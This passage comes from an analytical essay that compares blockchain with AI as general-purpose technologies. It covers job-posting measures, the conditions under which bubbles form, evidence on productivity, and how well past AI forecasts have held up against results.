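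- For wide use, they measured how evenly the postings that mention a technology are spread across industries.
- For continuing improvement, they counted the research jobs among those postings and also calculated the share that were research jobs.
- For invention in the industries that use the technology, they measured how evenly the research jobs are spread across industries.

They measured evenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for income inequality. One way to calculate it is to average the differences in postings between every pair of industries, then divide by twice the average number of postings per industry. Suppose five industries place 100 postings between them. If each places 20, there are no differences and the coefficient is 0. If one places 60 and the others 10 each, four of the ten pairs differ by 50 and the other six don't differ, so the average difference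 is 20. Dividing that by 40, which is twice the average of 20 postings per industry, gives 0.5. If one industry places all 100, the coefficient is 1. A low coefficient therefore means that a technology has spread widely.

The table gives the 2019 figures for some of the technologies, with each one's rank out of 16 in brackets.

| Technology | Gini, all jobs | Research jobs | Research share | Gini, research jobs |
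|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.65 (5) | 19,772 (1) | 13.0% (4) | 0.60 (1) |
| Cloud computing | 0.62 (3) | 11,274 (2) | 1.9% (13) | 0.63 (2) |
| Robotics | 0.57 (2) | 6,405 (3) | 6.1% (7) | 0.64 (3) |
| Telecommunications | 0.55 (1) | 6,354 (4) | 1.6% (14) | 0.74 (5) |
| 3D printing | 0.75 (7) | 1,569 (8) | 12.5% (5) | 0.82 (6) |
| Blockchain | 0.77 (9) | 524 (11) | 3.3% (11) | 0.89 (9) |
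| Quantum computing | 0.95 (16) | 378 (13) | 5.9% (8) | 0.95 (15) |
| Web 2.0 | 0.83 (11) | 137 (16) | 3.8% (9) | 0.98 (16) |

Five of the 21 technologies, including data science and big data, kept appearing in the same job postings as machine learning. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore treated the six as one cluster, represented by machine learning, which left 16 ranks. They concluded that the cluster was relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology. Telecommunications, which other researchers already counted as one, did worse than machine learning on three of the four measures.

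They called it "unlikely" that blockchain was a general-purpose technology at its current stage. The industry breakdown in their appendix suggests why. Of the 11,693 blockchain postings in 2019 with a known industry, about half came from professional and technical services, which include consultancies and IT contractors, and another 18% came from finance. Blockchain was also supposed to transform transport and government, but transport and warehousing placed 67 blockchain postings, compared with 1,790 for machine learning, and government placed 67, compared with 1,915.

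Some employers seem to have asked for blockchain skills because blockchain sounded modern. About a quarter of the blockchain postings also asked for skills in the "internet of things" (devices connected to the internet), and 21% asked for machine learning. The appendix includes an advertisement for a bilingual marketing specialist that listed social media, deep learning, blockchain and big data among the skills.

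### Machine learning would have failed in 2010

Goldfarb and colleagues point out that machine learning would not have looked like a general-purpose technology in 2010, when employers placed only 7,255 job postings for it. Its Gini coefficients that year were 0.78 for all jobs and 0.86 for research jobs. In 2019, blockchain had 15,829 postings and coefficients of 0.77 and 0.89. An enthusiast could have used those figures to argue that blockchain was where machine learning had been nine years earlier, just before machine learning took off.

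Machine learning and blockchain did differ in the share of research jobs, which was 13.6% for machine learning in 2010 and 3.3% for blockchain in 2019. But a high share is not a reliable early sign of a general-purpose technology, because it can mean either that a technology is improving quickly or that only researchers have any use for it. The gene-editing tool CRISPR had by far the highest research share in 2019, at 71%, and hardly anyone uses it outside biology. Across the whole set, technologies with a higher research share tended to have fewer patents.

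Passing the test counts for machine learning more than failing it counts against blockchain, because a young technology can fail and succeed later. The stronger evidence against blockchain is that it did not spread widely afterward. In 2024, only about 3% of German companies used it.

A job posting also does not show that anyone was hired or used the skill. The method ranks technologies against each other but sets no threshold for a general-purpose technology, so one would rank first even if none qualified. However, the researchers found that their measures predicted the number of patents on a technology five years later, even after controlling for its earlier patents. Their data also end three years before ChatGPT appeared, so the recent excitement about AI cannot have influenced the ranking.

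### Four conditions for a bubble

A bubble is a period in which an asset's price rests mainly on the hope of reselling it for more, rather than on its income or use. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Brent Goldfarb (not Avi Goldfarb of the job-postings study) and Kirsch studied why some new technologies produce bubbles. They warn against studying only famous bubbles, because technologies without bubbles may share the same features. So they examined 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, with and without bubbles, and then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent ones.

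They found four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

- **Uncertainty about who will profit.** In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the money in radio would come from broadcasting, from selling radio sets or from making the transmitters, so investors could find a reason to buy shares in all of them. After the US Supreme Court upheld Alexander Graham Bell's broad telephone patents, there was much less to guess about.
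- **Companies tied to the technology.** Investors must be able to buy something whose value depends on it. Someone who wanted to bet on electric cars could buy Tesla, while most of Ford's business was in other cars.
- **A compelling story.** Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927 persuaded many people at once that aviation had a future, and 127 aviation companies sold shares to the public afterwards. Neither polyester nor the laser had such a moment, and neither produced a boom and bust.
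- **Inexperienced investors.** Firms that had been in venture capital for less than five years made 10% of its investments in the early 1990s and 40% by 2000.

Goldfarb and Kirsch do not claim that these conditions are necessary or sufficient. Their best illustration is electric lighting, which produced a bubble in London but not in Cleveland, Ohio. In April 1879 Charles Brush lit Cleveland's main square with twelve arc lamps. Rich local businessmen financed his company and its offshoots and mostly kept their shares, which ordinary people could hardly buy. In London, small companies could list on the stock exchange, and traders settled their accounts only every two weeks, so speculators could buy shares they could not afford and sell them before they had to pay. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May the shares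 of London's Brush company lost £600,000 in value in three days.

Both cities had the same lamps but differed in who could buy the shares and how easily. The crash also did lasting damage, because Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, then passed a restrictive law. London still lacked electric light well into the 1890s, when New York and Paris already had it.

### Scoring blockchain and AI

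Each condition can be scored from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong), for a total of up to 8. These scores are rough judgements, and Goldfarb and Kirsch did not make them.

| Condition | Blockchain, 2017 | Blockchain, 2021 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about who will profit | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Assets tied to the technology | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Compelling story | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inexperienced investors | 2 | 2 | 1 |
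| Total | 8 | 8 | 7 |

Blockchain met every condition in both booms. Anyone with a phone could buy tokens, and hundreds of millions of people downloaded apps to do so. By 2021 the story had changed from shared business ledgers to digital collectibles, but it was no less exciting. It was still unclear what blockchain companies would sell to people who were not speculating.

The main uncertainty with AI is which companies will keep the profits. *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (American Affairs, 2026) describes Nvidia as having a near-monopoly on chips, while several large technology companies and smaller specialists such as CoreWeave compete to rent out the computers. AI developers also compete with each other, and the price of any given ability is falling fast. Investors who want to bet on AI alone can buy shares in CoreWeave, Nvidia or Anthropic. The evidence on inexperienced investors is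 weaker. Some speculators seem to have moved from crypto to AI shares, but companies like Microsoft and Google have paid for much of the data center construction from their own profits.

The scores would be a poor guide to timing. In a 2019 Maryland Today interview, *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, Brent Goldfarb said a bubble was forming in machine learning and called bitcoin "another burst bubble". Nvidia's quarterly sales have since grown more than thirtyfold, and bitcoin later rose far above its 2017 peak. An investor who sold everything after reading the interview would have avoided several crashes but missed far larger gains.

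Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom a bubble only if prices also fall afterwards. Blockchain prices have done so more than once. By that rule, nobody can yet say whether AI is a bubble, but some advice to investors already fits part of the definition. In May 2026 Fortune reported that Wells Fargo called AI a "euphoric" bubble and thought investors should ride it until it popped. Anyone who follows that advice is buying in order to sell to someone else before prices fall.

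### Railways and the internet were both

In February 2000 the online toy shop eToys was worth $7.7 billion, 35% more than the chain Toys "R" Us. Its sales for all of 1999 were $30 million, equal to a single day's sales at Toys "R" Us. In March 2001 eToys closed, with its shares at nine cents. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares rose from 1,005 in August 1995 to 5,132 in March 2000, then fell to 1,185 by September 2002. The internet did transform shopping, as eToys had said it would, but someone who bought the index at its peak had to wait until January 2018 to get their money back after inflation, not counting dividends.

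Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s was several times larger than the dot-com bubble relative to the economy, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch. Many investors lost their savings, but the railways carried passengers and goods for generations.

A bubble is therefore no evidence that the technology behind it will fail. It may even be weak evidence the other way, since a technology with many possible uses gives investors more stories to believe. The two questions need separate answers:

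| | Prices formed a bubble | Prices did not form a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose technology** | Railways in the 1840s; the internet in 1995–2002; electric light in London; AI, if its prices collapse | Electric light in Cleveland; AI, if profits catch up with its prices |
| **Not one, so far** | Blockchain in 2017 and 2021 | Polyester |

People who expect AI to repeat the history of the railways argue that builders always get ahead of demand. In the podcast *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, the journalist Derek Thompson put AI spending by the largest investors at about $700 billion a year. Mike Lenox, a professor at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, thinks that an AI bubble is already forming and that this is a normal phase of technological change. London's experience with electric light makes his view less reassuring.

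Thompson became less sure during 2026 because AI companies' revenue was rising as fast as the spending. He cites the payments firm Stripe, which said AI companies were growing revenue faster than any earlier generation of companies it had seen.

Fast growth does not guarantee enough revenue. If the equipment lasts five years and investors require a 10% return, each year's $700 billion of spending must bring in about $185 billion a year for five years, on top of running costs. If the companies keep spending at that rate, they will soon need more than $900 billion a year, or about 0.7% of world output. The true figure is somewhat lower because buildings last longer than chips, but customers will pay that much only if AI makes them considerably more productive.

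### What AI has done for productivity so far

By 2026 AI clearly met Bresnahan's first two criteria. More than half of German companies were using it, and the cost of a given ability was falling by a large factor each year. Whether AI meets the third criterion is less certain, because most firms use it for existing tasks and few have redesigned their work around it. The gains should therefore still be modest.

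If American workers had turned all the time they say generative AI saves them into extra output, productivity would have risen by a little over 2% between ChatGPT's release and the spring of 2026, or about 0.6% a year. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

Experiments suggest that the savings are real in some jobs, but people are bad at estimating them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of more than 5,000 customer-support staff, found that a program suggesting replies raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%, with the largest gains for beginners. In a trial published the same year by the AI testing group METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Programmers now have far better tools, so the slowdown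 is out of date, but the mistaken belief is still a reason for caution about surveys that ask people how much time they have saved.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%. The investment is enormous, but companies spend most of it on imports, which add nothing to US output. Including the effect of the stock market boom, he put the total at about 0.6%. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

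Furman's 0.3% and 0.6% figures measure spending, and a bubble also increases spending. Railway builders earned wages for laying tracks that never made a profit. If AI shares collapsed and construction stopped, most of the 0.6% would disappear, while any productivity gains would remain.

In *Russell's Teapot*, the economist Servaas Storm (2026) predicts that AI's net effect on productivity will disappoint and lists signs that the boom is near its end, including a shortage of cash at important AI firms and a price war between them. A price war would hurt the companies' shares but give their customers the same AI for less. AI's effect on productivity therefore might not disappoint, even if Storm is right about the shares.

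The evidence so far does not show whether he or the optimists are right, because both expect small gains in 2026. They disagree about 2030. If AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, the gains should grow as firms redesign their work. If the gains are still hard to find after most firms have used AI for a decade, the J-curve will no longer be a good explanation.

### Will AI spread as slowly as electricity?

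Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt those products. Methods can improve within months, but organisations, laws and habits change more slowly, and hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous have good reasons to adopt AI slowly.

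The early internet fits this view. Agrawal and colleagues describe a survey of 86,879 American workplaces in 2000, which found that email and web browsing had spread easily, even a little faster outside the large cities. Systems that required a firm to reorganise, such as software for managing all its customers, were more common in large cities, where experts were easier to find. Chatbots, like email, require no reorganisation, so their quick spread is weak evidence of how quickly firms will redesign their work.

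Adoption looks slow or fast depending on how one extends the figures. Generative AI took up about 4.1% of American working hours in the third quarter of 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach half of all working hours in about 35 years, which is close to electricity's pace, but if it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will get there in about eight.

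The AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do, replied to them in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argued, among other things, that doctors and lawyers were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. That weakens the claim that institutions set the pace of adoption, though asking a chatbot for a second opinion is a much smaller change than reorganising a hospital.

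A deeper objection is that AI might do some of the slow work of adapting firms to it, which would shorten the delay that economists have found with earlier technologies. Electric motors could not redesign a factory, so owners had to wait for engineers to learn how. An AI agent can rewrite a firm's software or draft a new procedure. AI companies are also among the heaviest users of their own models, so part of the feedback loop between makers and users runs inside a single firm. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which is a sign that this is already happening. Few jobs outside software consist mainly of well-specified tasks, so other industries may not speed up as much.

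Garfinkel (2023) writes in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that general-purpose technologies have usually transformed economies gradually because of obstacles to their use. But if AI came to replace human labour in most kinds of work, Garfinkel thinks the closest precedents would be the Industrial Revolution and the beginning of farming. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument weakens as firms become able to hand more of the work of reorganising to AI.

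## How AI forecasts have fared

The failure of several famous AI forecasts supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI spreads slowly. In the years before ChatGPT, carmakers, IBM and a leading AI researcher gave dates for driverless cars, computer doctors and the end of radiology as a job. Those dates passed without the predictions coming true, much as they did for blockchain. Since 2024 most errors have been underestimates, at least in forecasts of what AI models will be able to do.

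### Driverless cars, Watson and radiologists

In August 2016, Ford said taxi services would be using its fully driverless cars in large numbers in 2021. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Ford never launched its car, and Tesla had no robotaxis in 2020. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public that October, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

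Five years later Waymo was giving over 250,000 paid rides a week in several cities, according to the *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2025) from the anonymous website Intelligibberish. The scorecard reported that Tesla had perhaps eight driverless cars and that Musk had moved his date for a "widespread" service to the end of 2026. In February 2026 Waymo announced more than 400,000 weekly rides, around one in ten thousand of the several billion car journeys Americans make each week. Driverless cars had arrived, but their adoption fell far short of the forecasts.

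IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM said it would go on to help doctors choose treatments. In 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that it would use Watson in its campaign to end cancer. The center spent about $62 million, according to a University of Texas audit, and gave up without using the system on patients. IBM sold the main parts of its Watson health business in 2022, the year it announced the end of TradeLens. The quiz win was weak evidence that Watson would work in medicine, because a quiz question has one short answer, while patient records have gaps and specialists disagree about treatment.

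In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades this forecast a miss. The number of American radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and the Ledger quotes a 2025 paper that describes a significant shortage.

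Hinton forecast that software would read images better than people, while the Ledger scored whether hospitals would need fewer radiologists. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. But his advice made sense only if better software reduced the need for radiologists, and hospitals that took it in 2016 would have made the shortage worse.

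### Todd's scoring

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, checked 18 months of more recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18.

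Todd included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys about AI. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, he expected models to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. He had forecast higher scores than most of the panel on both tests.

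Hardly anyone foresaw the progress on unsolved mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts were more optimistic, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). Todd had put the chance of this by December 2027 at 7%.

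Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress of the previous months would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by a fixed number of points, when he should have expected them to multiply. A model that scores 2% and gains two points every four months reaches 12% after 20 months. If its score doubles every four months instead, it reaches 64%.

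### How far to trust that scoring

Todd mostly scored his own forecasts. Five were formal forecasts with ranges. Three of those ranges contained the result, and the other two were too low. Both misses were on mathematics and programming tests, where answers are easy to check and models have improved fastest, so they are weaker evidence than two independent failures would be. He left out robots and hospitals, where older forecasts did worst.

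The article also scored some forecasts before their deadlines, which biases its count toward underestimates. For example, superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, while Todd predicted $225 billion. When revenue reached $100 billion in July, the superforecasters' figure was already too low, but nobody can say Todd's is too high until January. This bias cannot explain a score of 94% against a forecast of 32%, but it may have somewhat exaggerated Todd's headline claim.

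He judges company leaders generously. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. According to Intelligibberish, he said after the deadline that this was true within Anthropic, and then that it was true on many teams. A prediction that takes 18 months to come true instead of six is a small error to someone asking whether AI will transform work this decade, but it would be a larger one to a manager who stopped hiring programmers in March 2025.

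The Ledger counts Amodei's forecast as a miss, along with Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only one of its five settled forecasts to come true was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the Ledger picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general.

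Elon Musk is the clearest case of a forecaster moving the date. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that in August 2026 Musk promised superhuman AI for everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus treats the two as one forecast with a new date, though they differ slightly because the new one leaves out physical work. Marcus has misjudged AI too. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast in July 2025 that AI would make rapid progress in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", but by October 2026 models had solved hundreds of open problems.

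### Other scorings

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast 2025 about a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that their median answers were close to the actual results on most tests. They expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Todd's panel answered months later and forecast for a date a year further off, and Todd's 32% was high for that panel. The Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of its respondents expected machines that could do every job by 2030. People with such views predicted the next year's scores better than superforecasters did.

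The forecasters sometimes guessed too high. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, and expected far more public concern about technology than there was. They underestimated scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

| Forecast | Kind | Median or individual forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | capability | 40% | 40.7% |
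| SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | capability | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench score, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | capability | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | capability | 32% | 94% by September |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 (most forecasters, in Todd) | adoption | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | adoption | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
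| Annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters, in Todd) | adoption | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | impact | 2% | about 0.6% |

An older tournament produced similar results over a longer period. In 2022, its 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which had come due by 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the AI results that occurred an average chance of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

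The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. So these forecasters do not underestimate every technology. An AI developer can raise a model's test score without anyone else's help, while making hydrogen cheaper requires companies to build new plants and find buyers, which is closer to what business blockchains needed.

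The tournament also gives a reason to be cautious about trusting long-run forecasts from people with good short-run records. Forecasters who were accurate on the short-run questions did not share a particular view on the long-run ones, such as the risk of human extinction. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace by the end of 2025. At that pace, a milestone that the scenario placed ten months away would take about 15. The August follow-up, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of that increase may come from dropping some old predictions from the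 count, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the scenario had overestimated results on SWE-bench Verified. The worst miss was again public attention to AI. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was by then earning about $65 billion.

Investors' forecasts have a longer record. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It scored 75% on industry (products, adoption and what companies would do), 63% on research, and 38% on investment and geopolitics, counting each partial hit as half. The ranking is shaky because the grades are self-assigned and only ten forecasts were about industry. It is still a counterexample to the claim that adoption is always harder to forecast than capability.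 But predicting that a named company will launch a product next year is much easier than predicting that most companies will have reorganised around it in ten years.

It is too early to fully score some ambitious forecasts. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades the main claims of a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, by 2027. The scorecard rates three claims as on track and one, that freely available models would fade, as wrong. The other four are open or too early to judge.

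### Why tests can settle forecasts

A forecast about a test score is easy to resolve if it names the test, the score and the date, and if the questions are written in advance, a program can check the answers, and an organisation publishes the results. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus asked *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* The answer was no, but models passed that score within the next nine months.

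Benchmark scores can rise quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A forecast made in March that a model would reach 90% by the end of the year would therefore be correct on the adapted setup but not yet on the standard one, so a careful forecast has to specify the setup.

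High benchmark scores can still overstate how well AI would do real work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, uses well-defined tasks with quick feedback, while researchers work with millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Watson's quiz victory had the same weakness as evidence. Mathematics is the best evidence that high scores can carry over to real work. Todd had expected a large gap between solving FrontierMath problems, which have known answers, and solving problems that no human had solved, but the gap turned out to be small.

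### Transactions per second

Blockchain had a similar measure, the number of transactions a network could process each second. Forecasts of it were easy to check, and blockchains did get faster. The Economist's 2015 comparison of Bitcoin with Visa made speed look like the problem engineers had to solve.

Speed was a poor guide to usefulness. Designers can make a blockchain faster by having fewer, more powerful computers agree on each entry, so faster blockchains tended to be more like the ordinary databases they were meant to replace. Speed figures can also include traffic that no customer asked for. Those for Solana, a fast public blockchain, have included the votes its computers cast to agree on new blocks.

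Speed mattered to the Australian exchange ASX, whose blockchain could not handle large settlement runs. But TradeLens would not have won over Maersk's rivals by processing cargo documents ten times as fast. An AI test measures performance on a sample of the work itself, such as repairing software. Blockchain's nearest equivalent would have been a trial that settled the same thousand trades on a shared ledger and on the existing system and compared the costs, and forecasters in 2015 could usefully have predicted its result.

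### What customers pay

Forecasters have missed revenue by a wider margin than any other measure of adoption, and always in the same direction. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. These are run rates, which extend recent revenue to a full year. Axios (2026) reported about $120 billion in late July, so the estimates differ by more than a tenth.

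The total also mixes two accounting methods. Suppose a customer spends $100 on a model through a cloud platform and the platform passes $30 to the developer. OpenAI would record $30 and Anthropic $100. If a quarter of Anthropic's $65 billion came from this difference, the August total would fall to about $89 billion, just under what superforecasters expected for the end of the year. The forecast would still have been too low, because five months of growth remained.

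You and Bye leave open how long the growth can last. Revenue grew more than tenfold after ChatGPT's release but only tripled in 2024. The 2026 surge from coding agents could fade in the same way, and may have begun to. The two companies nearly doubled their revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double it again. At that slower pace, they would end the year at about $250 billion, above even Todd's forecast.

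The two companies' sales, at $105 billion, are less than 0.1% of world output. If those sales tripled every year, they would approach the size of today's world economy in about six years, a calculation You and Bye call a way to think about the growth, not a reasonable forecast. Either the growth slows sharply before then or AI changes the whole economy.

### Forecasts for 2030 and beyond

The most careful long-range forecasts come from the panel Todd joined. Its answers from April and May 2026 appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The paper defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast resolves when more than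 half the panel agree that such a system exists.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, with a median year of 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. Newspapers tend to report the year without the "if it happens". The experts' two figures together imply about a 40% chance by 2050, and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s.

The definition is demanding, since one occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay the date, and this may explain part of the gap between 2050 and AI companies' forecasts. But the panel's short-run answers were soon out of date. The institute asked how long a software task models would be able to finish with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, while the survey was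 still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

The panel's long-term forecasts have changed much less. The average expert rated AI's likely impact by 2040 at 7.86 on a ten-point scale in the summer of 2025 and at 8.06 nine months later. A rating of 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among superforecasters, the rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

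In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public similar questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The staff respondents know the technology well, but they also do the kind of work at which AI has improved fastest, and they benefit if others share their optimism.

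A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. It reports that when the researchers fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median US adult's answers implied 5.4% growth in the American economy in 2030. The median employee's implied 17.1%, a rate that would double the economy in under five years. Most respondents had probably never predicted these growth rates themselves. The model turned their guesses about tasks into a growth forecast, much as PwC's model did with guesses about blockchain.

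### Impact forecasts that are coming due

There is less evidence on forecasts of AI's impact, because few have reached their dates in a form that anyone can check. In 2020 the World Economic Forum forecast that by 2025 automation would displace 85 million jobs and 97 million new ones would emerge. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) lists the 85 million figure among the famous misses, but nobody keeps a count of either kind of job.

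Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, says they were right. This was easy to predict because a single new technology rarely changes national totals within three years, but some of the same forecasters underestimated AI's test scores. Productivity figures so far are consistent with their forecast of no large effect.

Todd's related forecast about working time comes due next year. He expects AI to assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027, up from 5.7% at the end of 2025, and thinks this could still happen. His measure seems to match the survey of working hours by Bick and colleagues, in which the share grew by about half between late 2024 and the spring of 2026. At that rate, it would be about 9% at the end of 2027. Revenue has grown about fifteenfold over roughly the period the survey covers, so either companies are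 paying far more for each hour of use, or much of the spending goes on agents that run unattended, which a survey of workers would miss.

Amodei's forecast about jobs is the most watched. Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings* (2026) dates it to May 2025, when he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, or between May 2026 and 2030. When Bonney and colleagues studied American firms using AI, few had cut jobs because of it, but a firm can also stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts expect the share of newcomers among hires at 15 large technology companies to stay near its current low. Some of the experts blame AI. The companies also hired heavily in 2021, so a low share in 2026 would not by itself show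 whether those experts are right.

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains that this meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, engineering and mathematics. Models arguably meet that standard in mathematics. Redwood was sceptical of the date.

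In January 2026 Amodei also said that AI might take over most of what software engineers do within six to twelve months. There is no agreed way to measure "most", or to decide whether an engineer who spends the day instructing and checking agents has been replaced. His supporters and critics will therefore probably judge the forecast differently in January 2027.

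## How far the blockchain case should change an AI forecast

Since 2024, forecasts of AI's test scores have mostly been too low, but few forecasts of its effect on the economy have come due. People who doubt the economic forecasts often point to blockchain. Their argument runs like this:

1. Blockchain forecasts failed.
2. AI forecasts resemble them in source, tone and size.
3. Forecasts that are alike in these ways fail alike.
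4. So AI forecasts will probably fail.

### Who compares AI with blockchain

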